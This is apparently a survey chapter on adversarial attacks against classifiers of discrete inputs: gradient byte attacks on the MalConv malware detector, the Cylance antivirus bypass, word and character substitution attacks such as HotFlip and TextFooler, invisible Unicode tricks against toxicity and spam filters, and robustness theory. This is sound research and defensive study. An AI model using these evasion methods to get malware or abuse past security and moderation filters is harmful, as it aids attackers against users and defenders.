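MalConv first converts each byte to an embedding of eight numbers. It then divides the file into windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters to every window, each trained to respond to a certain kind of pattern. For each filter, the network keeps only the highest response anywhere in the file, a step called max-pooling. A small final part of the network turns the 128 results into a probability that the file is malicious. Raff and colleagues chose this design because the parts of a program can appear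 in almost any order, and because an otherwise harmless file may contain a few malicious bytes. After a month of training on two million files, MalConv reached accuracies of 94.0% and 90.9% on two test sets. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) also classifies raw bytes, using a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

The network uses an embedding because neighbouring byte values can have unrelated meanings. For example, 116 and 117 encode opposite jump instructions. A byte's meaning also depends on context, so 65 may be the letter A in a message, part of an instruction or a piece of an icon. If the network received the plain values, it would start by treating numerically close bytes as similar. With an embedding, it learns a position for each byte value instead. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) explains that, ideally, bytes that behave similarly end up close together.

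A wrong byte can also change how the processor reads the bytes after it. On ordinary PCs, byte 144 is a complete instruction that does nothing, while byte 184 begins an instruction that loads the next four bytes as a number. Changing 144 to 184 therefore makes the processor load the next four bytes as data instead of running them as code.

The first attacks on MalConv avoided the problem by changing only bytes that never run, either in data added to the file or in its unused gaps. Researchers later found ways to rewrite the running code as well.

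### From a gradient to a real byte

MalConv looks up each byte's embedding in a table, so there is no gradient for the byte value itself, but there is one for the eight numbers in the embedding. Two groups used this gradient in 2018, independently of each other according to *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018).

In *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018) applied the sign attack to the embeddings. They started with random bytes in the unused space, moved their embeddings step by step until the network classified the file as harmless, and then replaced each resulting point with the byte whose embedding was nearest.

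In the earlier example with "good" and "fine", a short step changed nothing after rounding. Rounding can also turn a gain for the attacker into a loss. In a toy embedding with four byte values and two numbers per byte, the attacker wants to change an unused byte of value 16, which sits at (0.5, 0.5). Near that point, the malice score rises by 1 for each unit of the first number and by 4 for each unit of the second. The attacker should therefore reduce both numbers to lower the score, and a sign step of 0.4 leads to (0.1, 0.1).

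| Byte value | Position in the embedding | Distance from (0.1, 0.1) | Predicted change in malice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (current) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.57 | 0 |
| 17 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.51 | +0.1 |
| 90 | (0.4, −0.5) | 0.67 | −4.1 |
| 203 | (0.9, 0.8) | 1.06 | +1.6 |

At (0.1, 0.1) the score would be 2.0 lower, but no byte has that position, and rounding to the nearest one, 17, raises the score by 0.1. A step of 0.8 ends at (−0.3, −0.3), where the nearest byte is 90, which lowers the score by 4.1. Whether the attacker finds this best byte therefore depends on the length of the step.

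Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, used a rule that does not depend on step length. From the current position z, they drew a line in the direction n in which the score falls fastest. For each byte i with position mᵢ, they computed

$$s_i = n\cdot(m_i - z), \qquad d_i = \lVert m_i-(z+s_i\,n)\rVert$$

Here sᵢ measures how far along the line the byte lies, and dᵢ measures its distance from the line. The rule discards bytes with a negative or zero sᵢ, which lie behind or level with the starting point, and picks the remaining byte with the smallest dᵢ. In the toy example, bytes 17 and 203 lie behind the starting point, so the rule picks byte 90, which is 0.15 from the line.

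Both rules assume that the gradient stays the same over the jump. In a real network it changes, especially because the attacker is altering many bytes in the same window. Kreuk and colleagues also stopped as soon as the unrounded points fooled the network, so rounding could have made the attack fail, though their results suggest that it rarely did. Later gradient attacks on large language models had the same problem, and rounding often made them fail.

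Kolosnjaji and colleagues trained a version of MalConv on half of a collection of 13,195 files and tested their attack on 200 malicious programs that were not in the training data. Adding 10,000 bytes to each program, about 1% of the network's maximum input, let 60% of them evade detection. Adding random bytes had little effect. In one example they examined, the attack had repeatedly inserted the same few byte values.

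Kreuk and colleagues needed only 500 to 999 bytes to evade their version about 99% of the time, and the altered programs behaved as before. The added block still worked in every case when they moved it elsewhere in the same file, and in 75% of cases when they copied it into a different malicious file. An attacker could therefore compute one block and reuse it, much as a spammer can reuse a list of harmless words.

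Their 99% rate probably reflects the training data as much as the attack. They took their harmless files from a fresh installation of Windows with some common software. Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, warn that detectors trained on files from a Windows installation may learn to recognise Microsoft's products instead of harmless programs in general. The malicious training files also lacked headers, which come at the start of a file and describe its contents. If the harmless files had headers, the network could tell the two groups apart without learning anything about malicious code.

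### Where added bytes work, and why

In *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) tested how far such results depend on the training data. They attacked three versions of MalConv: one trained on a small dataset like that of Kolosnjaji and colleagues, one on the public EMBER dataset, and one on a dataset as large as a security company would use. Their main attack appended bytes to the file and changed them with a single gradient-sign step in the embedding space. The table shows how many of 400 malicious files evaded each version.

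| Added bytes | Trained on 8,598 files | Trained on 900,000 files | Trained on 12.5 million files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 26% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 33% | 71% |

The best-trained detector was the easiest to fool. Suciu and colleagues think it had learned more about how bytes work together, which made a single gradient more informative. Random bytes never fooled any version. Bytes copied from the start of harmless programs fooled the small version, which had overfitted, on up to 9% of files, and the other two on at most 2%.

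They attribute the success of added bytes to max-pooling, which keeps only each filter's highest response, wherever in the file it occurs. Suppose a filter responds to a pattern typical of harmless software, and its highest response to a piece of malware is 0.2. If an added window produces 0.9, the network receives 0.9, with no record that it came from the end of the file. The original windows remain, so additions can hardly lower the responses of filters that detect malicious content, but they can outweigh those responses. The spam filters of 2004 had the same weakness. MalConv has it because it was designed to ignore position, so that it can handle programs whose parts come in any order.

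Changing bytes in a file's existing gaps had more effect per byte than adding new ones. On the EMBER version, changing an average of 291 gap bytes had the same effect as adding about 500. A gap shares its 500-byte window with original content that may already affect the network's output, whereas added bytes must fill a whole window themselves. But the gaps contain only about 2,000 usable bytes per file, and this attack never succeeded with more than 28% of files. Adding bytes is also limited because MalConv reads only the first two million bytes of a file. In a sample of 200 malicious programs, 13% were already too long for added bytes to have any effect.

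Two further results suggest that these attacks behaved differently from attacks on images. First, Suciu and colleagues tried to reproduce the attack of Kolosnjaji and colleagues, but none of their attempts evaded detection. This may be partly because their version represented empty space differently. They also saw some bytes cycle through the same few values without settling, which can happen because bytes change in discrete jumps. Second, when they tested files that had fooled one version of MalConv on another version, at most two in 400 evaded detection. Single-step attacks on images often transfer from one model to another, which helps attackers who can't see inside their target. Suciu and colleagues did not test whether stronger attacks on bytes transfer.

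### What the network had learned

Kolosnjaji and colleagues had noticed that the gradient was much larger at the start of a file than further on. The start of a Windows program holds its header, while the code that does the damage usually comes later. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, measured how much each part contributed to MalConv's verdict, using a method called integrated gradients:

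$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The method represents the file and an empty file as embeddings and follows the straight line between them. At each point on the line, it calculates the rate at which the malice score changes with each input. An input's contribution is its average rate multiplied by the total change in that input. The contributions add up to the difference between the two files' scores, so if the file scores 0.9 and the empty file 0, they sum to 0.9.

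In the malware that Demetrio and colleagues analysed, parts of the file header contributed more to MalConv's classification than the program's code did. MalConv even gave weight to header bytes left over from an older operating system, which modern Windows ignores. Because these bytes are the same in almost every program, the network presumably never had to learn in training that they are irrelevant. Raff and colleagues had themselves found that 58% to 61% of the regions MalConv relied on were in the header. They regarded this as progress, because earlier detectors based on short byte sequences had relied almost entirely on the header.

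Demetrio and colleagues then changed only 58 of these leftover bytes, using Kolosnjaji and colleagues' rule to choose the new values. This let 52 of 60 malicious programs evade the network. The attack added nothing to the files and changed far fewer bytes than the earlier attacks. The change was a tiny fraction of the input, but it was not hidden as a small change to an image is. An analyst would notice the odd values at once, and a defender could reset them to normal before the detector reads the file.

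### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber showed that a commercial product had a similar weakness. CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product then owned by BlackBerry, used a neural network to classify files by features extracted from them. Skylight's researchers found that it relied heavily on certain strings of text. They added harmless strings from a video game to otherwise unchanged malware.

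According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware*, the product then missed almost 90% of 384 malicious programs, including the ten most common that May. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported rate as about 85% and adds that Cylance's own tests found 50%. Even at 50%, an attacker would need only a couple of attempts. The bypass worked like the 2005 good-word attacks on spam filters, but it targeted a neural network instead of a linear filter.

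Within three days, BlackBerry (2019) replied that the technique was not a universal bypass, but worked against one component of the product in certain circumstances. The company said its fix added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when a few features carry too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. It also pointed out that the product had other defences, such as memory and script monitoring. In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) announced that the testing firm SE Labs had examined the fix at the company's request.

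Others doubted that this would be enough. In TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, one of the Skylight researchers argued that Cylance would have to make the model depend much less on strings, then retrain and validate it, which takes far longer than sending out a signature for a new virus. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings from working and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough freedom to evade the model, judging by how easily others had fooled neural networks that recognise faces or road scenes. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files would limit attackers, although the attacks on MalConv had been public for more than a year. It advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

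## Character and word substitutions in text, 2016 to 2021

While malware researchers were using gradients to choose bytes, others were using much the same mathematics to choose letters and words. But text has no equivalent of the unused gaps in a program file, where an attacker can write anything. People read the whole message or review, so every change has to look acceptable to them as well as mislead the classifier.

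### From image gradients to film reviews

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. The network classified film reviews as positive or negative. Its vocabulary had 10,000 words, each represented by 128 numbers. The network's loop makes the gradient harder to compute, but the attacker can unroll it. For a 71-word text, this means treating the loop as 71 copies of the same step and tracing the gradient back through them.

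The gradient showed whether raising or lowering each of the 128 numbers in a word's embedding would weaken the current verdict. No word in the dictionary had exactly the desired numbers, so Papernot and colleagues chose the word whose differences from the current one matched the most of these directions. For example, if the first two numbers should fall and the third should rise, a word that differs by (−0.3, −0.1, +0.4) matches all three directions, while one that differs by (−0.9, +0.2, +0.1) matches only two. The attack repeated this at other positions until the verdict changed.

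Papernot and colleagues made the network misclassify all 2,000 reviews they tested by replacing an average of 9 words in reviews of about 71 words. The network had been trained on these reviews and had classified them all correctly before the attack. On new reviews, its accuracy was only 78% even without an attack. The altered texts were also poor English. In one negative review, the attack replaced the opening "I" to produce "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". The researchers left preserving grammar and meaning to future work.

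### HotFlip

Matching signs ignores how much each number matters. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, instead estimated how much each possible replacement would raise the loss J. Write the token at position i as a row xᵢ of zeros with a single one. Replacing token a with token b changes a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's entry from 0 to 1, so the estimated change is b's rate minus a's rate:

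$$J(x_{i:\,a\to b})-J(x)\;\approx\;\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}\;=\;(e_b-e_a)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i}J$$

The second form follows because the model multiplies the row xᵢ by its table of embeddings. By the chain rule, b's rate is the product of its embedding e_b and the gradient at that position, and the same holds for a. Later work often uses this embedding form. For example, *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to choose words that make a model's output less useful for training a copy.

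In the toy embeddings from earlier, "good" is at (0.9, 0.2), "fine" at (0.7, 0.3) and "awful" at (−0.8, 0.1). If the gradient of the loss at "good" is (−2, −1), replacing it with "fine" should raise the loss by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and replacing it with "awful" should raise it by 3.4 + 0.1 = 3.5. The attacker never has to round to the nearest token, because the formula is applied only to real tokens. In the byte example, the same rule gives byte 90 directly, whatever the step length. However, the word that raises the loss most may also change the true answer, as "awful" does here.

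A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 allows 13,800 single-character replacements. Testing them all would take 13,800 runs of the model, while HotFlip estimates their effects from one run and one gradient computation. To combine several changes, it uses a beam search. At each step, the search keeps the ten most promising altered texts, computes new gradients for them and makes another change to each. HotFlip can also insert and delete characters, which it treats as a series of replacements because the later characters in the word shift.

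Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a network that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. By changing at most 10% of the characters, HotFlip fooled the network on more than 90% of articles, even when a wrong answer counted only if the network was at least 90% confident in it. With a confidence threshold of 50%, HotFlip changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. In one article about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the network's label from world news to science and technology. The attack could only create strings that were not in the vocabulary, so that it would not turn one real word into another. Readers classified the altered articles almost as well as the originals.

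This network computed each word's representation from its letters, so one wrong letter could move the representation a long way. When "local" became "loral", for example, its nearest neighbours included "moral" and "coral". People, by contrast, recognise a misspelt word from its context and overall shape.

Training on HotFlip's replacements cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%. Training on noisy embeddings, which correspond to no real text, cut it only to 87%. To save time, the attack used in training chose all its replacements from a single gradient, so the network was never trained against the stronger beam search. Al-Dujaili and colleagues had a similar problem with malware, where a better search revealed weaknesses in a defence trained on weak attacks.

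Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier of film reviews by replacing whole words. They required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and a similar embedding, and they excluded common function words such as "the". With one or two replacements per review, they found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right. They concluded that such examples posed less of a threat to word-level models.

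### When the estimate fails

Like the rules for choosing bytes, the formula assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole jump. Suppose the loss changes by 2d − 1.5d² after a move of length d. For a move of 0.1, the formula predicts a rise of 0.2, close to the true rise of 0.185. For a move of 1.5, it predicts a rise of 3, but the loss falls by 0.375. An image attacker can reduce this error by taking a shorter step, but a text attacker has to jump to another token, however far away it is.

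*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) tested how accurately gradients rank replacements in models that search engines use to match documents to queries. The top-ranked replacement was actually the best one only 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. Attackers therefore tend to use the gradient estimate to shortlist replacements, then run the model on each one. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), which attacks the same kind of model, also averages the estimate over several random replacements so that it depends less on the slope at a single point.

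Estimates for separate positions can't simply be added up either, because the effect of one word depends on the others. HotFlip's beam search reduces this problem by computing a new gradient after every change, but that doesn't help if the gradient itself is misleading. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a sentiment classifier altered so that its gradients pointed to unimportant words. HotFlip changed the original classifier's prediction on 31.7% of texts with a single replacement, but after one such alteration it needed two replacements to reach a similar share. Against another altered version, it wasted its first attempts on words like "the". An attacker who ignored the gradient and tested replacements directly could presumably still have found the words that mattered.

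### Candidates, constraints and search

HotFlip's 41 examples could mean that word-level classifiers were robust, or that its rules and its limit of two replacements were too strict. Most later attacks follow a procedure that makes these choices explicit. The attacker lists candidate replacements for each word, discards those that break constraints on grammar or meaning, and searches the remaining combinations for one that fools the model. The candidates and constraints define the perturbation set, and the search determines how much of it the attacker tries. The attacker needs only the model's scores, so the procedure works for black-box attacks.

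The set of possible versions is far too large to search completely. In the earlier example, replacing five words of a 50-word text, each with one of ten synonyms, gave about 2.1 × 10¹¹ versions. A greedy search tests every single-word replacement, keeps the best and repeats. That takes 500 evaluations for the first word, then 490, 480, 470 and 460, or 2,400 in total.

The greedy search can miss good combinations of replacements. Suppose replacement A lowers the score of the correct class by 2, while B and C each lower it by 1.5. A's effect overlaps with those of B and C, so combining A with either one lowers the score by only 2.5, while B and C together lower it by 3. The greedy search picks A first, so it never finds the best pair. Later theoretical work identified conditions under which the greedy search provably comes close to the best result.

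*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic search to find word substitutions that fool a classifier. The search starts with 60 copies of a text, each with one word replaced. For every replacement, the program takes the eight nearest words in an embedding adjusted to place synonyms close together, keeps the four that fit the context best according to a language model, and chooses the one that most helps the attack. It then combines pairs of the more successful texts, taking each word at random from either parent, and replaces another word in each child. If one parent has "horrific" for "terrible" and the other has "youngsters" for "kids", the child may inherit both. The search runs for at most 20 generations and evaluates the target classifier up to about 5,000 times.

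The genetic search attacked a recurrent network that classified 90% of film reviews correctly. It fooled the network on 97% of the reviews it had classified correctly, replacing 14.7% of the words on average. A search that made one replacement after another in a single text, instead of keeping a population of texts, succeeded on 52% and changed more words.

Alzantot and colleagues also attacked a model for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attack succeeded in 70% of cases. The sentences it could change averaged nine words, so a limit of 25% of the words allowed about two replacements. An attacker benefits from having more places to make changes, in text as in images.

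### TextFooler

The single-text search of Alzantot and colleagues chose words largely at random, which may explain much of its poor performance. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, returned to a greedy search but first ranked the words by importance. Their attack, TextFooler, deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct class falls. It then replaces words, starting with the most important and skipping function words.

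For each word, TextFooler collects up to 50 synonyms and keeps those with the same part of speech. It tries each one in the sentence and uses a separate model to discard those that change the meaning too much. If any remaining synonym changes the classifier's prediction, the attack picks the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that lowers the score most and goes on to the next word. In the 50-word example, the attack takes 50 evaluations for the deletions and at most 50 more for ten synonyms at each of five positions, compared with 2,400 for the full greedy search.

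The table shows the results against BERT on five collections of texts. Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each.

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Evaluations per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
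| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News by topic (AG News) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Real and fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

Older networks resisted the attack less well than BERT. One that had classified 89.2% of the long film reviews correctly got none right after TextFooler changed only 3.5% of the words. On a recurrent network, TextFooler succeeded with 99.7% of these reviews and changed 5.1% of the words. It succeeded more often than the genetic search and changed a smaller share of the words, although Alzantot and colleagues had shortened their reviews to 100 words.

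These percentages are not comparable to robust accuracy on images, because an image attacker has to stay within a cap fixed in advance, whereas TextFooler keeps replacing words until the classifier's prediction changes or it runs out of words. The share of words changed is an average measured afterwards. On AG News, it is more than nine words in a 43-word article, more than twice the rate in the example with five words out of 50. Accuracy would be higher if the attacker could change only two or three words.

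The attack depended on choosing the right words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in the short film reviews, chosen at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. Removing the attack's check on sentence meaning made less difference, lowering accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%.

The attack should therefore work less well when the classification doesn't depend on a small group of words. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports such a case, in which a greedy search used BERT to propose replacements against a detector of AI-written text. On 49 of 50 texts, no single replacement lowered the detector's score enough to be worth making, probably because the evidence was spread across the whole text. Jin and colleagues found a similar difference in fake-news detection, which the table does not show.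 They could easily make BERT label a real article as fake, but it was much harder to do the reverse, which is what someone spreading false stories would want.

Training on altered texts offered little protection. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 of them to the training data and saw no gain in robustness, although the network learned to classify those 1,000 almost perfectly. Jin and colleagues used such training to raise BERT's accuracy under attack on the brief film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%.

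Both kinds of search remain in use. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) still tests its defence with TextFooler and similar attacks, partly because the standard toolkit has few methods from after 2021. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) uses a genetic search against BERT. *PivotAttack* (2026) covers attackers who see only the model's final label. Its targets include the newer language models Qwen and Gemma. Its success rate against one model ranged from 12.9% on Yelp to 51.5% on short film reviews.

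### Searching for a distribution instead of a text

TextFooler does not use gradients, even when the attacker has full access to the model. Following a gradient directly can lead to a point that matches no word. Guo and colleagues avoid this by using gradients to optimise a table of probabilities, then drawing real texts from it.

The table Θ has a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into probabilities that add up to 1. At the start, nearly all the probability lies on the original tokens. The model can process a row of probabilities πᵢ if the attacker supplies the average embedding:

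$$e(\pi_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{V}(\pi_i)_j\,e(j)$$

If a row gives "good" a probability of 0.5, "fine" 0.3 and "awful" 0.2, the toy embeddings average to (0.50, 0.21). This point changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the attacker can compute a gradient. But it is a blend of three words, and a blend may fool the model when none of the words does. Guo and colleagues therefore add random noise g before the softmax and divide by a temperature T, a method known as the Gumbel-softmax:

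$$(\tilde\pi_i)_j=\frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j}+g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V}\exp\big((\Theta_{i,v}+g_{i,v})/T\big)}$$

The noise changes which token has the highest value from draw to draw, and a low temperature gives that token nearly all of the weight. If two tokens have values of 2 and 1 after the noise is added, their weights are 73% and 27% at T = 1. At T = 0.1, the first gets 99.995%. The model then receives something very close to a real token, but the formula still has a gradient.

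The attack looks for the table that minimises

$$\mathcal L(\Theta)=\mathbb E_{\tilde\pi}\big[\ell(e(\tilde\pi),y;h)\big]+\lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}_g(\tilde\pi)+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho_g(x,\tilde\pi)$$

The first term, averaged over random draws, reaches zero when the target model h scores a wrong class above the true class y by a chosen margin. The second is the negative log-likelihood, which is high when a language model g assigns the sequence of tokens a low probability. Without it, the attack on one news article produced strings such as "Thecom Commission". The third penalises loss of meaning. It uses contextual embeddings to match each token of the original text x with the most similar token in the new text, and gives rare words more weight than common ones. The two weights λ set how strongly the attack favours fluency and similarity. A lower weight on similarity allows larger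 changes and lets the attack succeed with fewer attempts.

A table with a good score can still produce texts that don't fool the model, so the attacker draws up to 100 texts from it and tests them one at a time until the model misclassifies one. On four datasets, two of news and encyclopedia articles and two of reviews, the attack reduced the accuracy of BERT, GPT-2 and a third language model to below 8%. GPT-2's accuracy on Yelp, for example, fell from 97.8% to 2.9%. Each successful text took about 20 seconds to produce.

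The table of probabilities also worked against models that the attacker couldn't inspect. Guo and colleagues optimised the table on GPT-2, then sampled up to 1,000 texts from the table and tried them on BERT. They needed only BERT's final labels.

| Texts | BERT's accuracy before attack | After texts drawn from the GPT-2 table | Average tries on BERT | After TextFooler | Average tries on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
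| AG News | 95.1% | 8.8% | 107 | 12.6% | 357 |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 2.6% | 43 | 6.6% | 743 |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 8.5% | 116 | 13.6% | 1,134 |

The counts exclude the work on GPT-2, but a company watching for suspicious traffic would see only the attempts on its own model. Single texts transfer much less well than a table, from which an attacker can keep drawing new texts until one works. BERT still correctly classified 88% to 90% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had successfully altered to fool two older networks.

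Another problem is that the model splits text into tokens by fixed rules, which may not produce the tokens the attack chose. The attack may choose "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the model may split that word into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected only about 2% of tokens and rarely spoiled an attack. A more serious limit is that the method can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, because the table has a fixed number of rows.

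*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) kept the older approach of moving embeddings and rounding them to words, but limited the replacements for each word to typos, dictionary synonyms and words that BERT represents similarly in the same context. The attack rounds after every gradient step, so the search stays close to real text. It cut the accuracy of a BERT model that predicts star ratings on Yelp from 70.6% to 2.4% while changing fewer than 5% of the words. Together with the results of Guo and colleagues, this suggests that gradients are still useful for attacking text, although discreteness makes them harder to use.

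### Changes that readers cannot see

All these attacks leave visible traces. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) described changes to text that readers cannot see. Computers store text as sequences of codes, and different sequences can look identical on screen. An attacker can therefore change the codes a classifier reads without changing what a person sees.

Boucher and colleagues tested four kinds of change. An attacker can insert characters that take up no space, or swap a letter for a lookalike from another alphabet, such as the Cyrillic А for the Latin A. Control characters for languages written from right to left can make a scrambled sequence appear in the normal order. Other control characters delete a neighbouring character on screen, though the classifier still receives the deleted character. If an invisible character splits "awful" after the second letter,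 the reader still sees "awful", but the model may receive "aw", an unknown symbol and "ful".

The attack needed no gradients. Using lookalike characters, reordering or deletions, it lowered the performance of IBM's toxic comment detector by up to 75%. Against an entailment model, it targeted each of the three possible answers for every pair of sentences. Because one of the three is the correct answer, the success rate was about a third before any changes were made. Five changes per text raised it to 80.0%, or 79.6% when the attacker saw only the labels. Ten changes worked about as well as several visible attacks on words and characters, and an attacker can make many more than ten because the text looks the same however many it contains.

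Criminals used zero-width characters to evade filters before researchers studied the technique. *Fall of Giants* (2021) tested these characters on commercial text services two months before *Bad Characters* appeared, and it mentions a 2018 phishing campaign that used them to hide links from Microsoft's filters.

Changing a text's character codes without visibly changing the text is the closest equivalent to adding faint noise to an image. It alters the model's input substantially, though, because whole tokens disappear or change. It is also much easier to undo than image noise, because the correct codes can be worked out from the displayed text, while the exact original of a noisy image is unknown.

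Software can remove invisible characters, apply any deletion codes and put the remaining characters in the order in which they are displayed. Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models that Boucher and colleagues tested, including IBM's, probably because those models already ignored them. Lookalike characters are harder to handle because Unicode, the standard list of characters, is too large for a complete table of replacements to be compiled easily. A more general defence turns the text into an image and reads it back with character recognition. In a test on a translation model, this stopped every attack except some that used lookalikes, but recognition errors lowered the quality of ordinary translations by 6.2%.

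Replacing lookalike letters with their usual forms can help a great deal, even when the table of lookalikes is incomplete. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, lookalikes got 41% of AI-written texts past the detector, but only 2% after this replacement. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular large language models recognised many lookalikes without such a table, though not all.

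In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent altered spam to phones and filtering services, using only changes that survived delivery over a real network. Every messaging app, filtering service and public model they tested was vulnerable. Training their own filters on altered messages protected well against new attacks of a similar kind, but much less against lookalike characters and other changes to the underlying character codes when the training had not included them.

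## Whether discrete inputs are protected in theory, 2018 to 2024

By 2018, attackers had fooled many classifiers of emails, programs and texts, but each result applied only to the models tested. Theorists began to ask whether every classifier of symbol sequences must make mistakes close to most of its inputs. Because an adversarial example does no harm if nobody can find it, they also asked how much computation an attacker needs to find one.

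### Why most random sequences lie near an error

If someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times, the number of heads almost always falls between 4,850 and 5,150. Suppose a classifier classifies the record of the tosses and makes a mistake whenever the record contains at least 5,117 heads, which happens about 1% of the time. An attacker can turn a typical record, with 5,000 heads, into one that the classifier gets wrong by changing 117 entries. About 99% of records contain at least 4,884 heads, so changing at most 233 entries, or 2.3% of the record, is enough to cause a mistake on nearly all of them, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time.

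Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that, on random bits, no classifier with a 1% error rate is harder to attack than the one in the coin example. They relied on an older theorem about sets of bit strings. Among sets with the same probability, those shaped like the error set in the coin example have the fewest strings within a given number of changes of them. Any other error set with the same probability is therefore at least as easy to reach. For strings of n random bits, about 2.34√n changes are enough to raise the error rate from 1% to 99%, or 234 changes when n is 10,000.

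Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. It also occurs with symbols other than bits, as long as they are independent of each other. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, applied an inequality by the mathematician Michel Talagrand:

$$\mu(S_b)\;\ge\;1-\frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\mu(S)}$$

Here μ(S) is the probability that a random input falls in the error set S, and S_b contains every input within b changes of S. For n = 10,000, μ(S) = 0.01 and b = 300, the exponent is −90,000/10,000 = −9, and e⁻⁹ is about 0.000123. Dividing by 0.01 gives 0.0123, so at least 98.8% of inputs are within 300 changes of an error, which is 3% of their length. This bound gives a somewhat higher number of changes than the exact result for bits because it covers independent symbols with any number of possible values. Later experiments on language models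 counted the attacker's choices in bits instead.

The number of changes needed grows with the square root of the input's length, so long inputs are more exposed. With a million symbols, 3,000 changes, or 0.3% of the input, give the same 98.8%. With 50 words, the attacker needs 22 changes, or 44% of the text. For a text of that length, the right-hand side is negative at 15 changes or fewer, so the bound guarantees nothing about an attack that swaps five words.

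In this theory, images are no better protected than discrete inputs. Earlier proofs had covered points on a high-dimensional sphere and points from a bell-shaped distribution, which are simple mathematical stand-ins for continuous data such as images. Mahloujifar and colleagues derived those results and the one for symbols from the same general theorem, so discreteness alone does not keep inputs away from errors.

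### What the theorem assumes

Symbols in real texts and programs are not independent. After "New", the word "York" becomes more likely, and one byte of machine code often determines which bytes can sensibly follow. Root and Kon (2024), in *Classifying the Concentration of the Boolean Cube for Dependent Distributions*, give an extreme counterexample to concentration in which half of all inputs are all zeros and the other half are all ones. A classifier that errs on the string of ones is wrong half the time, but all n symbols in the string of zeros must change to reach that error. Concentration still fails if every other string has a tiny probability rather than zero probability.

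Root and Kon then studied how tightly the distances from random inputs to a fixed string cluster around their average. For dependent bits, the clustering depends on the string and on how strongly earlier bits affect later ones. If that influence is weak, bounds close to those for independent bits still hold. These results can't be used to calculate how far real texts lie from a classifier's errors, but they show that the 3% figure need not apply to real texts.

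Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, used Talagrand's inequality in the other direction. They considered images in which an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount, much as a text attacker replaces a few words. Suppose some classifier withstands ε changed pixels on all but a share δ of images. Then for at least one class, a share of at least 1 − δ of its images lies in a region with a volume of at most

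$$C\,e^{-\varepsilon^2/n}$$

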